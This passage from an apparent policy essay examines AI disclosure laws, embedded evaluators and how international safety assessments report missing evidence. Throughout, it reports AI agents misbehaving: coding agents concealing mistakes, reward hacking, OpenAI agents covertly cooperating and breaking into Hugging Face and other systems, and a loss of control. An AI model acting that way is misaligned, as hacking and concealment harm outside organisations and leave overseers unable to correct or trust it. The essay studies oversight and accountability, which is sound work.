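California's law has almost the opposite gap. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but a loss of control generally counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack and that Wiener called this a mistake. Governor Newsom then ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according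 to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

It is too early to say whether these laws have made developers more open with the public. OpenAI began publishing lists of incidents in September, a month after the European law's powers took effect. But volunteers had just exposed wiki posts by OpenAI's agents, so nobody can say how much the law contributed.

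### Matching the remedy to the ignorance

Ezell and Bucknall propose seven categories of policy for countering harmful information practices. The policies would help with different kinds of ignorance, as the coding agent example shows.

- *Limiting confidentiality protections* helps with withheld knowledge. A company that has counted how often its agent conceals mistakes could no longer refuse to reveal the rate just by calling it a trade secret.
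- *Protecting people who report risks* helps when outsiders don't know that the withheld knowledge exists. An employee could reveal that the company had made the count, or that a manager had cancelled it. A safe harbour for outside researchers would do something similar for people who test the product themselves.
- *Expanding legal privileges* helps with facts that staff are afraid to write down. If opposing lawyers couldn't obtain an engineer's safety memo, the engineer would have less reason to keep quiet.
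- *Altering liability and immunity rules* can make strategic ignorance less attractive. A court might treat a company that avoided an easy check as if it had known the answer, while a company that looked and promptly reported a fault might receive some immunity.
- *Externalising risk assessments* helps with selective disclosure, because an outside assessor can choose the tests and report the bad results. This works only if the company doesn't control the assessor.
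- *Improving scientific oversight* could reduce both selective disclosure and industry's influence on what researchers study. Registration would be one method, and public grants that ignore industry-funded output would be another.
- *Mandating experimentation* helps with undone science, because the company would have to make the count.

Legal privilege conflicts with limits on confidentiality. Privilege encourages people to write down what they know by keeping the records secret, while the limits are meant to make such records public. A broad privilege for safety research would have kept some of the most revealing tobacco memos out of court. A narrower one could protect an engineer's opinion about a fault but not the test data behind it.

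A duty to publish can't reveal a result that doesn't exist, and a duty to test would produce only a bad measurement if nobody has a reliable method yet. In that case, someone would have to fund research on a better method.

### Cost, security and paperwork

Compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones, which is why New York exempts developers below its revenue threshold. Revenue is a convenient but crude measure of danger. A small company could build a model that is very good at hacking before the company has many customers, and outsiders would learn nothing about the model through New York's rules.

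Security is a better reason to limit who sees a report than to have no report. A government file of weaknesses in frontier models would be valuable to thieves, and each agency that holds a copy increases the risk of theft. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would spare each state from building its own system, but it would put many companies' secrets in one place.

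Companies can also comply in form while committing to little. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a lawyer might advise the developer to promise very little in it. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the EU's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has 36 people in its evaluation unit, so it would have to choose carefully what to check.

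The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues that governments should not treat information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing, because the resulting rules could be too broad to act on or too narrow for real oversight. The concern is fair, since a regulator that receives thousands of trivial alerts could miss a serious one, and an engineer who needs to fix a flaw today can't wait for a formal report.

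Disclosure duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems, as the economists' models predict. This applies to incident reporting too, because a company can't report an incident within 72 hours unless it notices it. OpenAI took months to notice its model's wallet payment, and a rival that monitored less might have had nothing to report and looked safer. Incident rules therefore work better with a minimum standard for monitoring, so that companies can't reduce their reports by monitoring less.

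### Evaluators inside the company

The European Commission's *Call for participants*, a notice dated 27 November 2026, describes a proposal called *embedded evaluation*, which would give independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office plans a workshop on the idea in January 2027. The notice points to published proposals from the AI Evaluator Forum, the research centre GovAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research.

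Embedded evaluators could solve several problems that have limited outside testing. They could examine a model months before release, ask staff why a study had stopped, and use the logs to check whether the coding agent behaves differently in tests. The Commission suggests that their access might include internal-only models, training data, incident records and advance notice of new training methods.

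After a year beside a company's staff, embedded evaluators may come to see things as the staff do, or hope for a job there. The Commission asks whether evaluators should rotate and whether they should have to wait before taking such a job. The drawback of rotation is that a newcomer needs months to learn where a large company keeps its records. Embedded evaluators are also a security risk, since each could leak or steal what an employee could. And a company might use their presence to reassure the public even if they had little freedom to object.

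Much depends on what evaluators could publish. If they had the same access as employees, they might also have to keep what they learned confidential, and the public would have to trust that someone inside was looking out for its interests. The Commission asks on what grounds a company could redact or delay a report, for how long, and whether the report should say if the missing material affects its conclusions. It also asks whether evaluators should be able to publish what access they received and what the company refused. If they could, outsiders who find no figure for the coding agent might learn whether the company had never made the count or had made it and withheld the result.

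## How international risk assessments record missing evidence

Few government ministers will read a system card or an evaluator's report. They are more likely to read an assessment in which an expert panel summarises the research. If the panel writes only that evidence on concealment by coding agents is limited, a minister can't tell whether the problem is too hard to measure or a company has the figure and won't release it.

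### Who writes and reviews the assessments

The best-known assessment grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Ninety-six experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). More than 100 contributed to the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). About 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated an advisory panel for each edition. The writers had full discretion over the content, and neither edition recommends policies.

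AI companies reviewed drafts of both editions. The 2025 edition lists 14 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The 2026 edition lists 18, now including OpenAI, as well as 30 civil society organisations. Critics of the industry had larger roles than the reviewers did. Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor were in the writing group for both editions, and Alondra Nelson was a senior adviser to both.

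It makes sense to show developers a draft because they can correct mistakes about their own models. But they also hold much of the missing evidence, and the published lists of reviewers don't show what anyone asked the writers to change. It would be good to follow the UN's climate panel, which publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies.

The 2026 edition puts an asterisk beside some references. In its list of language models, 11 of the 12 references have one, including those for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The exception is the reference for Apertus, which Swiss public institutions built. The asterisk evidently marks company material, but not everything that company researchers write. The references for AlphaFold 3 and PaLM-E, both largely Google's work, have no asterisk, perhaps because one paper appeared in a journal and the other at a conference. The asterisk also doesn't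 show whether an outsider could have repeated the tests described in a reference.

A bigger limitation is that both editions summarise existing research, and the 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. If developers published their good results and withheld the bad ones, even a fair summary of the literature would be too optimistic. An asterisk can alert readers to this bias but can't correct it.

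In 2025 the UN General Assembly established a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. In July 2026 the panel (2026) published a preliminary report that represents a "broad consensus", which means that no member has to endorse every point. A week later Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report left unresolved how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence.

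### What the assessments say is missing

Three short passages show how differently the assessments describe gaps in the evidence.

The first is about o3, an OpenAI model whose early test results came out after work on the 2025 edition had finished. Bengio added a note saying that there was "no public information about its real-world capabilities" and no evidence yet of its impact on the world. OpenAI may well have known something about what the model could do, because its staff could try it on real work, but nobody could know its impact, because OpenAI hadn't released it. Bengio lists these two gaps separately, but he doesn't distinguish them when he tells policymakers that they will often have to decide "without having a large body of scientific evidence available". A government could have asked OpenAI what its staff had seen o3 do, but no request would have produced evidence of its impact.

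In the second passage, from the executive summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that harms from AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images are well documented, but that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited". They don't give a reason in the summary. Victims may not report these crimes, police may not record whether the criminal used AI, or companies may not have shared how many accounts they closed for fraud.

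Elsewhere the same summary does separate technical causes from institutional ones. The technical causes are that researchers understand little of what happens inside models, and that there is an "evaluation gap", where tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The institutional cause is that "developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary", which is a frank statement given that several of those developers reviewed the document. But the summary doesn't connect this incentive to any particular gap, not even the evaluation gap, which might shrink if outsiders could compare test results with usage logs.

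The UN panel's report contains the clearest of the three passages. It says that, despite some legal duties to disclose, "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". A reader learns who has the data, who receives it and who makes the selection. Thirty pages later, the panel lists seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, and it doesn't say for any of them who holds the missing data. The panel doesn't sort these gaps by cause, but a rough sorting of four of them is possible:

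| Gap on the panel's list | Likely cause | What might close it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI raises productivity across whole economies | Too early to know | Time and better economic data |
| Whether rules on AI work | Few people have measured it | Money for studies |
| Environmental costs | No standard method, and figures that companies keep private | An agreed method and a duty to report |
| How much AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons | Difficult experiments, and some results too dangerous to publish | More trials, and confidential access for assessors |

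The panel correctly describes the environmental gap as a lack of standardised measurement and reporting, but IBM and Writer published figures without a standard. A minister who read only the panel's list might fund research on measurement and not think to ask companies for the figures they already have.

None of the three passages mentions that evidence may be missing because someone deliberately avoided collecting it. This kind of gap is the hardest for a panel to identify, and closing it would require a duty to run the missing test or let someone else run it.

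### When experts have seen different evidence

Experts can disagree because they have read different evidence. The UN panel reports that employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Economists can read both studies and argue about why the results differ.

Experts on coding agents may not have seen the same evidence. Suppose one member of a panel has read 500 of a developer's logs under a confidentiality agreement and thinks concealment is common, while another has read only the published cases and thinks it is unusual. Reporting that "experts disagree" would suggest that the science is unsettled, even though the two might agree if they had read the same logs. In a similar case, METR accepted Anthropic's claim about automated research only because of tests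 that weren't in Anthropic's report. A panel could ask its members to declare which conclusions rest on evidence their colleagues haven't seen, without revealing what it is.

Assessments can also appear to disagree because their dates or definitions differ. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quoted Bengio, now the panel's co-chair, as saying that the three conditions for a loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's definition is also easier to meet, because it requires only that people can't reliably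 direct, constrain or stop a system.

The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty about this risk as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Readers can easily take "no reliable estimate" to mean "probably fine".

### An illustration: is serious misbehaviour rare?

As an illustration, suppose a panel is considering whether to print this claim: "Serious misbehaviour by AI agents in developers' internal tests is rare."

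It is mostly possible to know whether the claim is true of past tests, once the panel has defined "serious". If the definition includes reward hacking, which means getting credit by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, the claim is false. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack headed one part "Reward hacking is a common problem in training and evaluations". The claim could still be true of agents that break into other organisations' systems.

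The panel would also need to decide what "rare" means. Suppose independent reviewers read the logs of 10,000 test runs chosen at random and find no break-ins. The highest rate $p$ that is still reasonably consistent with this result satisfies

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05,$$

which gives about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03 percent. That sounds rare, but a developer that runs a million tests a year could still have 300 break-ins, or about six a week. If the reviewers recognise only half of the break-ins they read about, the limit doubles to 600 a year.

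Developers hold most of the records, though victims have some of their own, but developers may not have read the records they hold. According to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Hugging Face locked the last agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, after other agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. For most of a week, OpenAI had the evidence, but apparently nobody there knew about the attack.

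Outsiders can't calculate what share of cases the developers have published, because they don't know the total. OpenAI had listed 19 by mid-October. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and examined events between 26 June and 13 July. They state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The account is good evidence, but it covers only one attack at one company.

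Developers chose most of the incidents that have been published, and victims and volunteers forced the disclosure of some of the others. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* offers two readings of OpenAI's disclosure. Either the company deserves credit for reporting the attack, or it confessed early because the police were already investigating. The second reading raises the question of how many similar incidents outsiders have never heard about. That question is speculative, but the published cases would not be a random sample under either reading.

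A reader can be very confident that serious incidents happen, and at more than one company. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, note that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. But a reader can't be confident about how common such incidents are. The lack of reports from other developers is little help in judging this, because outsiders don't know how hard each of them has looked.

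The panel might then print:

> AI agents in internal tests at OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other organisations' systems (high confidence). Outsiders cannot say how rare this is, because developers hold most of the test records and the published cases are not a random sample.

This wording is longer than "data on prevalence remain limited", but a minister reading it would know whom to ask and what to ask for, and it contains no accusation that anyone is hiding anything.

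### Should an assessment say who is responsible?

Some critics want the assessments to go much further. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's attempt at neutrality is political because its definition of AI omits the people who develop and train the models. He approves of one bullet point in the panel's report, which attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, but thinks much of the rest of the report undermines it.

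*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack. It says the brief presents corporate misbehaviour as a technical mystery, in phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is a program that stores software packages). It argues that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the company should be liable.

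This criticism is partly unfair. The brief includes a note on language, which Tucker and colleagues quote, that traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". If training teaches agents to cheat, somebody has to find out how, regardless of who pays for the damage. But the critics are right about the effect of the wording. The panel says in its press release that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", and a reader can't tell whether OpenAI overlooked them, or Hugging Face, or both. The panel could have named who overlooked them without a theory about anyone's motives.

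A panel writing a consensus report has good reasons not to name causes. It would need something like the tobacco memos to write that a company avoided a test because it feared the result, and a panel that summarises published research has no power to demand such documents. It also depends on companies' goodwill. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on METR's investigation, which was possible only because OpenAI gave the investigators access. A company that expected an accusation might refuse to cooperate next time.

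Accusations could also make the panel look partisan. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes a "fragile equilibrium" between governments, which need assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence. Institutions lose their authority when they fail to keep this balance. The UN panel has members from the United States, China and Russia, so if it accused American companies of bad faith, some governments would probably treat its next report as diplomacy rather than science.

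These objections apply to claims about motive. They are much weaker against statements about who holds the evidence, which the assessments already make. The UN panel said that developers choose what government experts see, and Bengio and colleagues went further by naming an incentive, but neither had to prove what any executive was thinking.

A panel could do the same for each gap it lists, by recording who holds the data, whether the panel asked for it and what the holder replied. For example, it could write "We asked four developers how many internal tests they ran, and three declined", which anyone could check. The panel could also print the companies' reasons, such as protecting customers' privacy or not keeping such a count. It could record the same details for governments. Hiscott and colleagues report that the White House has a framework for evaluating frontier models and isn't releasing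 it publicly.

Publishing a company's refusal would still lose the panel some of that company's goodwill. The panel would have to put the same questions to every developer, because otherwise the developer it asked most often would look the most secretive. Sometimes the panel wouldn't know whether the data existed and would have to say so.

Evidence of motive occasionally becomes public. After the tobacco companies' files were opened, an assessment that attributed doubts about smoking to scientific uncertainty would have been wrong, even if it sounded neutral.
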